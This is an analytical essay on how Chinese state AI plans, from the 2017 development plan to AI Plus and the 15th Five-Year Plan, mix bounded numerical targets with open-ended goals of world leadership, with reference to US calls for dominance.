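# How China's state AI plans and statements on AGI frame their goals, compared with US calls for dominance

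## What makes a state's goal bounded or open-ended

China and the United States have the world's strongest AI industries, and their governments describe their goals for AI differently. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Chinese officials also insist that AI must stay safe and under human control. In its official documents, the US government writes about winning a race and keeping dominance. Taken at face value, the contrast suggests that China has finite goals for AI while the United States wants to stay ahead indefinitely. This difference would matter most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, because it would affect how hard each country pushes to build it.

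The contrast between the Chinese and US strategies is easy to overstate. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics noted that both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed it up, although the strategies can look like opposites, with American labs racing to AGI and Chinese firms spreading open models through the economy. Tone is a poor guide to whether a goal is bounded, so it helps to begin with two goals that sound alike.

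### Two goals for 2030

By 2030, China aims to have world-leading AI and a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion at 2017 exchange rates.

Statisticians can settle whether China has met the trillion-yuan goal by adding up the industry's value and comparing the total with the target. They may disagree about which firms belong to the industry, but once they have decided, the total either meets the target or falls short. No such total can settle whether Chinese AI leads the world. That requires choosing what to compare, such as models, chips, research papers or factories that use AI, and then measuring every other serious contender too. The answer could also change in January 2031 because of developments in other countries, even if nothing changed in China.

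The trillion yuan is a threshold target, a fixed number that a country sets out to reach. World leadership is a relative goal, which a state defines by comparison with others. China's own growth always helps it reach the threshold, but growth by its strongest rival can cancel China's gains on the relative goal. If China climbs from 80 to 160 on some scale while its rival climbs from 100 to 220, China doubles its level but the gap widens from 20 to 60.

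"World-leading" can also be read more loosely as "among the leaders." Several countries can share that position, so the goal need not set them against each other as sharply. But it is still relative, because a country that stops advancing will drop out of the leading group.

### Four tests

A bounded goal is one that a state can fully meet, because it names a level, a date or a scope at which the goal is complete. An open-ended goal has no such point, so that more always counts as better. Most official goals mix the two, and four questions help to take them apart:

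- Does the goal have an end date?
- Does it name a level that an outsider can check?
- Can the state meet it whatever a rival does?
- Does anything in the text tell officials when to stop, or limit the means they may use?

A goal with an end date can still be open-ended. "World-leading by 2030" sets a deadline for gaining the lead but doesn't limit how long the state will try to keep it, and governments don't plan to give up a lead soon after winning it. Goals that begin with "keep" or "maintain" usually have no deadline.

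A target can be checked only if it has a unit and a method of counting. China's national plan for 2026 to 2030 has both for research spending, which is to grow by more than 7 percent a year. Growth is calculated in constant prices, according to a note in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, so inflation does not count toward the target. The same paragraph of the plan includes the hope of "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields", but it has no list of fields and no method for judging who leads.

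Whether a state's goal is bounded depends partly on whether rivals can undo it once it is reached, rather than merely slow it. American export controls on advanced chips may slow Chinese AI firms and delay their reaching a trillion yuan. But once those firms have earned that much, American progress can't undo it, whereas it can take away a lead.

People often confuse ceilings with side constraints when asking whether a state would stop. A ceiling is a level beyond which a state does not intend to go. A side constraint, such as "under human control", limits how a state may pursue a goal but not how far. A threshold target also sets no ceiling. Once the AI industry passes 1 trillion yuan, the target is met, but further growth is still allowed.

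A requirement that AI stay under control might still limit how capable a state lets it become, because a government that took the requirement seriously would have to stop if nobody could show that a more capable system would remain controllable. But that limit would rise as methods of control improved, and it would exist only if some body had the job of checking and the power to halt development. A promise of control is therefore worth more when it names who will check and what will happen if a system fails.

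The table applies the tests to the two Chinese goals for 2030 and to three made-up ones.

| Goal | End date | Checkable level | Safe from a rival's progress | Stopping point or limit on means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| World-leading AI by 2030 | For arriving only | No | No | None |
| World-leading AI by 2030, under human control | For arriving only | No | No | Limit on means, no stopping point |
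| Higher spending on AI research every year | No | Yes, year by year | Yes | None |
| A permanent lead in AI over every other country | No | No | No | None |

A goal can pass one test and fail another. It can also be open-ended without involving a rival, as the spending goal is. Dependence on rivals deserves the most weight, because it ties one state's effort to another's.

A goal that is never met gives a government a constant reason to go faster. A government that has reached its trillion-yuan target needs a new argument for the next push, while one that wants to lead can justify going faster each time a rival releases a better model. If two governments both want sole leadership, neither can slow down alone, for instance to test its systems longer, without setting back its announced goal.

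Bounded goals do not guarantee restraint, since a government can replace each one as it falls due. China's planners estimated the core digital industries at 10.5 percent of the economy in 2024 and set a target of 12.5 percent for 2030, and they may well choose a higher figure after that. A series of finite targets can last as long as a race, but it forces officials to decide again every few years, and the next target need not depend on what Americans have done.

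### Who speaks for the Chinese state

The tests apply to words, and in China it matters who issued them. Alice Miller, a former China analyst at the CIA, holds that a comment's authority depends on its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) recalls a headline in *The Guardian* from the winter of 2016–17 that said Chinese state media wanted China to plan to take Taiwan by force. The source was an editorial in the *Global Times*, a mass-market tabloid.

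The Chinese Communist Party holds the highest political authority in China. Within its Politburo, power rests with a seven-member Standing Committee under the General Secretary, Xi Jinping, according to Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*. The State Council, led by the premier, ranks below them and runs the government. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the party holds the real power even inside state bodies, through direct reporting lines and internal party committees. A State Council plan therefore has the party's authority behind it as well as the cabinet's. The State Council issued both of the country's major AI development programmes, the 2017 plan and the August 2025 AI Plus programme for spreading AI through the economy and society.

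Ministries and agencies come next, and they write nearly all of the AI regulations that firms must obey. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, legislation in China consists of laws from the national legislature, State Council regulations, and rules from ministries and local governments. A development plan for one technology does not count as legislation. Its force comes from the rank of its issuer and from what superiors do to officials who ignore it. Local governments followed the 2017 plan with their own AI policies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A city's target is evidence only of how that city interpreted Beijing's policy.

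MERICS's *Read the CCP's policy priorities* (2025) says that the party sets the outline of policy and the government fills in the details. According to Wang's RAND study *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), officials and selected scholars debate in internal papers, and a top body (typically the Politburo) approves the result before the party's media publish it. The result is often a fixed phrase, a *tifa*, which lower officials repeat word for word. In 2013, for example, party leaders announced a change of policy by changing the description of markets' role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive". Exact wording is therefore informative, but a uniform public line reveals little about how much disagreement came before it.

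Party media have a ranking too. In the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, editorials rank highest, followed by articles by an unnamed "commentator" and then ordinary articles. The first two carry views that the Central Committee, the party's leading body of several hundred members, has approved. *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, is an important outlet, but a piece there by a single scholar has less standing than a text that a committee wrote or approved. Articles in the *Global Times* have hardly any standing. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that such low-ranking pieces are still a useful guide to the bounds of acceptable debate.

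Scholars' statements are the hardest to interpret as evidence of the state's goals. The Central Party School and the state academies send the leadership internal research reports, and a phrase from one of these can become national policy. Their published articles don't have that authority. When a Chinese professor warns about AGI or calls for a race to it, this shows only that the view is permitted. The view becomes evidence of what the state wants when its wording appears in a text from the Politburo or the State Council.

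MERICS treats repetition across high-level meetings, documents and leaders' speeches as a strong sign of priority. Wang is wary of drawing political conclusions from word counts in a single speech. Most of that criticism doesn't apply to comparing documents of the same rank over time.

### Five-year plans and their two kinds of target

The five-year plans are the highest-ranking documents that contain numbers. China has had them since 1953, and the national legislature approved the fifteenth, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. On the same day it passed a law that gives the planning system a statutory basis, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). The early plans were Soviet-style lists of steel tonnage and head of cattle. Since the 1990s, Hofman (2026) writes in *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan*, they have served as a strategic guide and as a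 way for party leaders to coordinate a very large country.

Article 4 of the new law gives a plan three jobs: to state the country's strategic intentions, to fix the government's priorities, and to guide and regulate the conduct of "social actors". *Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026), which compares the Chinese text with its drafts, shows that this last term replaced the narrower "business entities". Ministries, provinces and cities write their own plans to fit the national one, and yearly plans divide its main numbers into annual portions. The State Council reviews progress halfway and at the end. China's targets are firm but can be revised in between, if the State Council proposes a change, the party leadership consents and the legislature's standing committee approves it.

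Each numerical target in the national plan is either binding, meaning the government must meet it, or anticipatory, meaning the government expects the economy to meet it. Some translators call anticipatory targets "guiding" or "indicative". *2 targets encourage green development* (Wang, 2016) reports how Xu Shaoshi, then the planning minister, explained the difference. He said that particular agencies and regional governments are given tasks to meet a binding target, and that superiors re-evaluate the officials' performance if they fail. For anticipatory targets, the state's job is to create favourable policies and laws and let firms do the rest. In the current plan, the target of 25.8 percent forest cover is binding, while the target of 7 percent growth in research spending is anticipatory. Hofman counts fewer than 40 percent of the current plan's indicators as binding, compared with almost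 60 percent in the plan for 2016 to 2020.

Anticipatory targets seem to be soft but still carry some weight. MacroPolo's *The Post-Target Paradigm* (2021) calls them "soft targets" with no political mandate. Hofman, however, writes that the plan's indicators shape how the party judges officials and that meeting them is key for promotion. The law gives his view some support, since Article 34 makes implementation of the whole plan an important reference in judging regions and departments. The distinction between anticipatory and binding targets matters for AI because targets for an industry's growth are normally anticipatory. Binding targets mostly cover public services, the environment and security, where the state controls the outcome.

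Firms and banks instead read the plans to learn where support will go. Under Article 27, central government money goes first to the tasks and projects in the plan. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society noted in the DigiChina forum that major Chinese banks were stepping up lending to technology firms around the time the fifteenth plan appeared, with some aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30 percent. A goal can serve this purpose without a number. A lender who sees "world-leading" beside an industry's name learns that Beijing will welcome loans to that industry, even though nobody can say when the goal will be complete.

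## The 2017 plan and its milestones for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The 2017 plan mixes threshold targets with relative goals, often in one paragraph. Two of its three deadlines have passed, so both kinds of goal can be compared with results. The State Council finished the text on 8 July 2017 and published it on 20 July. Four specialists on Chinese technology policy translated it within two weeks of publication as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

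The planners believed China was behind developed countries in AI. They ranked it second in the world for AI papers and patents and said it led in speech and image recognition, but they saw large gaps in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and far too few top researchers. Wang Zhigang, then a vice minister of science and technology, described the same weaknesses in an interview with Xinhua, the state news agency.

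### Three steps

The 2017 plan called for China's AI technology and applications to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020, and for its AI industry to be in the top tier internationally. By 2025, China was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies and applications, and AI was to be the main force behind the upgrading of Chinese industry. By 2030, its AI theories, technologies and applications were all to be world-leading, and the country was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center".

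Each step also has two monetary targets, one for the core AI industry and one for the related industries it is supposed to help grow.

| By | Core industry (yuan) | Yearly growth from previous step | Related industries (yuan) | Yearly growth from previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion | – | Over 1 trillion | – |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion | 21.7% | Over 5 trillion | 38.0% |
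| 2030 | Over 1 trillion | 20.1% | Over 10 trillion | 14.9% |

To meet the plan's targets, the core AI industry would have to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025, or about 21.7 percent a year. Over the whole decade, it would have to grow by about 21 percent a year and the related industries by about 26 percent. The target growth rate for the related industries falls abruptly from 38 percent a year before 2025 to 15 percent a year afterward, which probably reflects a preference for round numbers more than any forecast.

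The planners did not list the sectors that belong to the core industry. They set targets for *guimo* (规模), "scale", which could mean revenue, output or value added, and did not say whether to adjust for inflation.

### The goals under the four tests

The table applies the four tests to the plan's main goals.

| Goal | End date | Checkable level | Safe from a rival's progress | Stopping point or limit on means |
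|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020: technology and applications level with the advanced world | For arriving only | No | No | None |
| 2020: industry in the first echelon | For arriving only | No | No | None |
| 2020, 2025 and 2030: size of core and related industries | Yes | Yes, given a definition | Yes | None |
| 2025: some technologies and applications world-leading | For arriving only | Partly, since one clear lead might do | Mostly | None |
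| 2025: AI the main force in upgrading industry | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| 2025: first AI laws, ethical norms and ability to assess and control AI security | Yes | Partly | Yes | Limit on means |
| 2030: world-leading overall | For arriving only | No | No | None |
| 2030: "primary" innovation centre | For arriving only | No | Depends on the translation | None |
| 2030: holding the "commanding heights" of AI | For arriving only | No | No | None |

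Only the industry-size targets pass the first three tests, and even for those someone must supply a definition. The relative goals are for China to draw level first, then lead in some fields, then lead overall. The plan sets no milestones after 2030, but the State Council described the 2030 goals as a foundation for joining the front rank of innovative countries and becoming an economic power, and it hoped that AI would start a cycle of growth lasting a decade or even several. The plan also sets no milestone for AGI. The Chinese phrase for it, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, appears once, in a list of research topics, with no date.

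The plan's competitive language is strongest in the passages without numbers. In the opening paragraph the State Council wrote of building China's "first-mover advantage" in AI, and it later called AI "a new focus of international competition", in which China must "firmly seize the strategic initiative". By 2030 China should be "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". These phrases describe goals that rivals cannot share, because only one country can move first and an army that holds the high ground denies it to others.

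This language also appeared in a call for research proposals, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, which described a strategy of running alongside the leaders (*bingpao*, 并跑) and then running in front (*lingpao*, 领跑). The call offered 560 million yuan of central government money for 22 research tasks, and most projects had to raise at least twice their central funding from other sources.

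In 2017, officials gave different accounts of how competitive the plan was. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Wang Zhigang called it a major step towards making China a global leader in science and technology, while another vice minister, Li Meng, denied that it was meant to challenge other countries' status. Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, one of the plan's translators, thought that foreigners were paying too much attention to rivalry. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) describes planners as mainly concerned with China's own problems, such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population and transport in its largest cities. The line in the table about upgrading industry fits Creemers's reading. But the State Council's plan aims both to solve domestic problems and to take the lead in AI.

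### "Primary" or "major"

The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) sets a goal for China to become a *shijie zhuyao* (世界主要) AI innovation centre by 2030. *Shijie* means "world". How far the goal excludes rivals depends partly on *zhuyao*, which can mean "primary" or "major". Chinese has no articles and rarely marks plurals, so the grammar does not show whether there is one such centre or several.

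Translators have rendered the plan's 2030 goal differently. DigiChina's team wrote "the world's primary AI innovation center". The Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) has "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world", which is weaker but still implies a single centre. Elsa Kania, who worked on the DigiChina translation, used "premier innovation center" in her own commentary. Chinese state media used a softer version in English. China Daily's *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà)* (July 2017) had "one of the major artificial intelligence innovation centers globally", and a Xinhua service was still using nearly the same words in 2021.

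State media were writing for foreigners and so had a reason to prefer the softer English, which makes the rest of the Chinese text better evidence. The State Council used *zhuyao* in both senses. It means "main" where AI is to become the *zhuyao* force behind industrial upgrading, and "major" where the plan refers to the world's *zhuyao* developed countries, since there are several of them. The second phrase is the closer match to the 2030 goal, because both begin with *shijie zhuyao*. In the same sentence as that goal, the State Council also wrote of joining the front ranks (*jishen qianlie*, 跻身前列) of innovative countries, an expression for entering a group that it also used for China's level in AI science and technology. "A major centre" is therefore the more likely reading, though the Chinese doesn't rule out "primary".

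If the word means "primary", only one country can meet the goal at a time, and China would have to displace the United States. If it means "major", both countries can meet it, and China could argue that it already has. The State Council gave no way to measure a centre, and the goals of being world-leading and holding the commanding heights are the same under both readings, so the translation has little bearing on whether the goal is ever complete.

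The Chinese text calls for theory, technology and applications to be world-leading *zongti* (总体), or "overall", so China could lag in some fields and still meet the goal. The DigiChina and Foundation for Law and International Affairs translations omit the word from this goal, while China Justice Observer (2017) translates it as "generally".

English versions of the plan have also blurred the difference between its goals. The Chinese text uses *xianjin* (先进), "advanced", for the 2020 goal and *lingxian* (领先), "leading", for 2025 and 2030. The Foundation's translation understates the 2030 goal for the industry's competitiveness by using "advanced". China Daily's summary overstates the 2020 goal by saying China would catch up with the world's "leading" level.

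### The ministry's product targets for 2020

In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees most of the industries concerned, issued an action plan for 2018 to 2020. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) has the details. Where the State Council had written about echelons and heights, the ministry set performance levels for individual products:

- Speech recognition in Chinese should be 96 percent accurate on average across different settings, and over 92 percent accurate from five metres away.
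- Face recognition in complex, moving scenes should detect over 97 percent of faces and identify over 90 percent correctly.
- Translation between Chinese and English should be over 85 percent accurate.
- Chips for AI in data centres should perform 128 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision, and over 1 trillion per watt.
- Smart televisions should make up over 90 percent of the television market.

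Most of these goals are bounded, though a system that scores 96 percent on clear recordings may do much worse on a noisy street. The ministry also wanted standard test data sets by 2020. Some of its medical targets are hard to reconcile, since the best imaging systems were to detect over 95 percent of certain common diseases but miss fewer than 1 percent.

The ministry also set a relative goal, an international competitive advantage in several key areas. But officials could ask firms to meet the numerical targets. In 2018 they followed up with the *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation* (2018), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In it they named 16 application areas, set goals for 2020 in each and invited companies to apply for support.

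At least one of the product targets seems to have been met early. In December 2019, China Electronics News' *人工智能* ("Artificial intelligence", 2019) reported that the main speech platforms, including those of Baidu, iFlytek and Sogou, were more than 97 percent accurate. That would exceed the ministry's 96 percent target a year early, if the companies tested in settings as varied as the ministry had in mind.

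### How large is the AI industry?

Whether China's AI industry met its 2020 target of 150 billion yuan depends on who was counting. In 2019 the Internet Society of China, an industry body, put the country's AI market at 33.9 billion yuan for 2018 and predicted 71 billion for 2020, less than half the target, according to Xinhua's *China's AI market to reach 71b yuan in 2020* (2019). The first official figure came from Wang Zhijun, a vice minister at MIIT, who said that the core industry had reached 51 billion yuan by the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). It would have had to triple within a year to meet the target. The market research firm IDC counted only $6.27 billion for 2020, or about 43 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China to become major impetus to global AI market growth* (2020).

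In January 2021, four months after Vice Minister Wang Zhijun spoke, Xinhua reported that China's AI industry had grown by 15.1 percent in 2020 to 303.1 billion yuan. The data came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT. That growth rate implies about 263 billion yuan for 2019, five times Wang's figure for that year. CAICT must have counted more firms, or more of each firm's business. China had reached twice its 2020 target by CAICT's count, though it had been heading for a clear miss by Wang's.

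Officials may have widened the definition so that the target could be met, but the planners could also have had a wide definition in mind from the start. The Internet Society's figures imply a market of about 22 billion yuan in 2017. To reach 150 billion in three years, the industry would have had to grow by 89 percent a year, and planners who expected that are unlikely to have set a target of only 22 percent a year for the next five years. If the starting point was several times larger, the planned growth would be much steadier.

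Later official figures still use the wide count. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026), a research report on the AI industry, puts the core industry at more than 900 billion yuan in 2024, up 24 percent from 2023, with 1.2 trillion expected for 2025. In January 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice minister at MIIT, gave the same estimate for 2025, according to China Daily (2026). At a national conference in February, officials said only that the industry had passed 1 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). In March the minister, Li Lecheng, put it at more than 1.2 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026).

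By these figures the core industry was three times the State Council's 2025 target, and it passed the 2030 target five years early. The figure of 51 billion yuan for 2019 cannot belong to the same series, because the industry would have had to grow by 78 percent a year to reach 900 billion by 2024. CAICT reported much slower growth, of 15 percent for 2020 and 24 percent for 2024.

A rough extrapolation shows how much the definition matters. If the narrow count had grown from 2019 at the same pace as CAICT's, it would have reached about 230 billion yuan in 2025, short of the 400 billion milestone. At 42 percent a year, the rate the Internet Society forecast for 2020, it would have reached about 420 billion and just met the milestone. Either way, the 2030 milestone of 1 trillion yuan would be some years off.

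*China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma, 2026) reports a third, wider count from the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another institute affiliated with MIIT. CCID estimated that China's "AI core sector" had revenue of 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025, four times the minister's figure, after growing 54 percent a year since 2023. It forecast 12.6 trillion for 2030. These numbers look closer to the 2017 plan's targets for related industries, which were to pass 5 trillion in 2025 and 10 trillion in 2030. If CCID is counting roughly the same thing, China narrowly missed the 2025 milestone for related industries while tripling the one for the core.

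### After the trillion

China seems to have treated the 2017 plan's target of 1 trillion yuan as a milestone rather than a final goal. In early 2026 Li Lecheng announced as good news a figure that met the target, but Xinhua's report of his remarks does not mention the target. On the same day, the premier's annual work report called for large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors and new infrastructure projects for very large computing clusters.

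The next day Zheng Shanjie, who heads the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main planning agency, told reporters that AI-related industries would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). This is the 2017 plan's other threshold for 2030, unchanged after nine years. With the smaller threshold already met, officials turned to this one, and they also had newer targets in the AI Plus programme and the 15th Five-Year Plan.

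The 10 trillion target does not look demanding. Reaching it from CCID's 4.77 trillion would take growth of about 16 percent a year, less than a third of the rate CCID reported for the two years before. If the industry keeps anything like its recent pace, it will pass the target early too.

The State Council ordered yearly and mid-term evaluations of the plan, and told officials to adjust it and its projects in response to progress and new developments in the technology. Those provisions include no instruction to slow down once a target is met, so passing the trillion removed one argument for expansion but left others, including growth and international rivalry. At the forum where CCID presented its forecast, Wang Yiming, a former deputy director of a State Council research centre, called AI a new frontier in competition between major powers.

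### World-leading by 2025?

The 2025 goal of leading the world in "some" technologies was undemanding. By the State Council's own account, China had met part of it by 2017, because the same plan described Chinese speech and image recognition as world-leading. Officials later made similar claims. Wang Zhijun called the same two technologies world-class in 2020, and Li Lecheng said in March 2026 that China had ranked first in the world for downloads of open-source AI models over the past year. Outsiders can check that lead, and it matters for how widely Chinese AI spreads. But it reflects only the popularity of models that are free to download, which excludes the most capable American models.

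CAICT was more reserved in January 2026, when its researchers wrote that China had made important progress in some key technologies, a phrase close to the State Council's wording for 2020. They ranked the leading Chinese cloud companies in the top tier worldwide for use of large models. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, was processing 30 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day in October 2025, compared with 42 trillion at Google.

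Even a clear lead would be weak evidence that the plan had worked. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, writing with Creemers in 2017, expected private companies to put China among the world leaders in several AI applications by 2030, whatever the government did. They also doubted that one nation could lead in AI generally, because the field is so varied. A firm might build the world's best language technology for Chinese speakers, for example, but be unable to sell it in other languages. Creemers compared the plan to a Santa's list and contrasted it with the American moon landing, a goal so simple that everyone could see when it was complete.

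Officials' targets show that they think China is still behind in chips. In 2025 MIIT invited companies to take on a set of AI projects. The guide for applicants, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, includes a chip for training large models. By 2027, two years after the 2025 milestone, its computing power at 16-bit precision should be at least 90 percent of that of advanced international chips. In 2017 the ministry had asked for a fixed 128 trillion calculations a second. The new target is just as easy to check, but it rises whenever foreign chips improve. Because the 2030 goal is to be world-leading only "overall", officials could declare it met even if a gap in chips remained.

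## The AI Plus targets and the 15th Five-Year Plan

In its 2017 plan, the State Council measured progress by the size of the AI industry and by China's rank in the world. In August 2025 it added a measure of how widely the country uses AI. The main document of the AI Plus programme, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), calls for smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for their users, to reach a usage rate of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. It also says that by 2035 China should have "fully entered" a new stage of development, with an intelligent economy and a smart society.

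The programme is meant to add AI to things that people, firms and governments already do. The State Council picked six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. Its suggestions include crop breeding, virtual teachers, health assistants, companionship for the elderly and early warnings for the police. None of these uses requires AGI, and phones and assistants already on sale in 2025 could count toward the targets.

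The goals for 2027 begin, in CSET's translation, with "take the lead in achieving" the integration of AI with the six fields. The Chinese phrase, *shuaixian shixian* (率先实现), means to achieve something first, which could mean ahead of other countries or ahead of the rest of Chinese society. Nothing else in the programme's dated goals ranks China against other countries.

### What the percentages count

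The State Council did not define the rate in its targets, so they are less precise than they look. The Chinese text uses one term for both years, *pujilü* (普及率), the extent to which something has spread. CSET's translators used "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, which could mislead English readers into thinking there are two measures. The Chinese text also has *deng* (等), "and so on", after devices and agents, so the list of things to count is open-ended.

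The State Council's examples of devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. It did not say whether the percentage refers to people, households, firms or devices in use. Nor did it say whether a user needs both a device and an agent to count. Suppose that out of 100 people, 80 own an AI phone, 30 use an agent, and 25 do both. If either is enough, the rate is 85 percent, well above the 2027 target. If both are required, it is 25 percent.

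Chinese officials can define usage targets precisely enough for statisticians to measure them. An annex to a Chinese plan for 5G mobile networks sets a target of 85 percent for individual use, which a note defines as the number of 5G users divided by the national population. Users count only if the billing system lists them as active 5G network customers at the end of the reporting period. The annex also sets a target of 45 percent for the share of large and medium-sized industrial firms that use 5G in their operations, and the note names the official classification that decides which firms are large or medium-sized.

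Officials have since filled part of the gap for AI. In 2026, MIIT, the commerce ministry, the market regulator and other departments introduced national standards that define what makes a device intelligent, sort devices into grades and specify how to test them, according to researchers at CCID (2026). The standards could help statisticians decide whether a particular phone counts, but they do not cover agents, and product standards cannot determine whose use to measure.

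### Why a usage rate has a ceiling

A usage rate, once defined, cannot exceed 100 percent. The targets rise from 70 percent at the end of 2027 to 90 percent at the end of 2030, and at that pace China would reach 100 percent by the middle of 2032. World leadership has no such limit, and rivals cannot all hold it, whereas every country could reach 90 percent usage at the same time.

The 100 percent ceiling applies only to the share of users, not to how often they use AI, how capable the AI is or how much computing power it needs. Someone who asks a phone one question a week might count the same as someone who runs a hundred agents all day. The meaning of "new-generation" can also change, and officials could restart the count whenever a new kind of device appears. A country could therefore reach 100 percent and go on building more powerful models for decades.

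### Targets at ministry level

Ministries turned AI Plus into plans for their own sectors, with targets that are easier to count. In manufacturing, eight bodies led by the industry ministry (MIIT) issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The plan's opening section sets a goal of having three to five general-purpose large models, the kind behind chatbots, in deep use in manufacturing by 2027. The plan also sets targets of 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical uses.

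The target of three to five models is bounded because it has a number and a date, and American progress cannot undo it. Unusually, it is a range, which suggests that officials wanted factories to settle on a few models instead of dozens. Five is not a strict ceiling, though, since a sixth model would hardly count as a failure. The ministry also decides what "deep" use means.

MIIT can meet some of its targets by its own decisions, such as its plan to select 1,000 "benchmark" companies. Getting ordinary firms to adopt AI is harder. More than 30 percent of larger manufacturers were using AI by the end of 2025, the minister, Li Lecheng, said in remarks reported by Xinhua. If the 70 percent target applied to those firms, the share using AI would have to more than double in two years.

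The same paragraph of the manufacturing plan sets goals relative to other countries. By 2027, China's AI industry should be "firmly ranking among the highest in the world" in scale and in its ability to support other industries, and China should have a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem. The National Development and Reform Commission's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), issued with the National Energy Administration, has similar goals for energy. The Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) has similar goals for schools and universities.

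| Sector plan | Countable goals | Relative goals |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | By 2027: 3 to 5 general-purpose models in deep use, 1,000 agents, 100 datasets, 500 typical uses | By 2027: scale "among the highest in the world", "globally leading" open-source ecosystem |
| Energy | By 2027: at least 5 specialised models in deep use, at least 10 demonstration projects, 100 typical uses, 100 technical standards | By 2030: technology and applications at a "world-leading level" |
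| Education | None | By 2030: global influence "among the best in the world" |

The energy plan sets numerical targets for the nearer date and a world ranking for 2030. This spares officials from guessing in 2025 how many models the power grid will need in 2030, but it also makes the later goals more open-ended. The ministries have brought back the world rankings that the State Council mostly left out of AI Plus. They may be repeating the 2017 plan, whose goal of world-leading AI by 2030 still stands.

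### Signals or working targets

Many observers doubt that officials will ever check whether the 70 and 90 percent targets are met. Rebecca Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, describes the targets as aspirational goals rather than indicators that officials could act on. She wrote the paper for the Berlin research institute MERICS shortly before the legislature adopted the five-year plan. She endorses the view that Beijing uses the numbers to signal to party officials and firms where it expects them to direct their efforts. Ministries and provinces provide the detailed roadmaps.

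Chongqing, a province-level municipality in the southwest, is a good test of her view. In December 2025 its government issued an AI Plus action plan with a target of over 70 percent by 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and over 80 percent by 2027. In July 2026 it published a plan for the rest of the decade, *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). The plan's table of 13 indicators includes a usage rate of 90 percent by 2030 but has only a dash for the 2025 level.

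Chongqing's officials had promised to pass 70 percent within about a year, but seven months later they still had not published a baseline. They also wrote that the city would build up its statistics on the intelligent economy and its monitoring of key AI indicators, in line with national arrangements. One would expect this if the percentage began as a signal and the measuring came later.

Chongqing's officials classed the usage rate as anticipatory, along with ten other indicators. The two binding indicators require that illegal information make up at most 5 percent of training data and that at least 90 percent of what models generate pass inspection. A note under the table states, more plainly than most Chinese documents do, that the indicators are only for guidance and do not cap the total volume of any industry. The officials presumably wanted to reassure investors that the target of 1,000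 AI companies was not a limit.

Policy signals can still lead to a lot of spending. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, described in the DigiChina forum how local governments raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without regard for demand or local grid capacity. She reads the 15th Five-Year Plan as Beijing's attempt to regain control over where data centres are built. An undefined usage rate could have a similar effect, because a city that wants a high figure can hand out devices and count them, whether or not anyone finds them useful.

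Arcesati argues that AI should be judged by whether it brings lasting productivity gains, and that output per worker in each industry would be a more revealing measure than the number of robots in use. This seems right as economics, but it would make the goal more open-ended, because output per worker has no fixed limit, while usage can't exceed 100 percent.

### Twenty indicators and none for AI

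The 15th Five-Year Plan, which outranks all the sector plans, mentions AI 52 times by Martin Chorzempa's count, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Yet none of its 20 main indicators mentions AI. Eight are binding, according to the table in EUCLERA's translation. They cover years of schooling, carbon emissions per unit of GDP, the share of non-fossil energy, fine particles in city air, surface water quality, forest cover, and the capacity to produce grain and energy.

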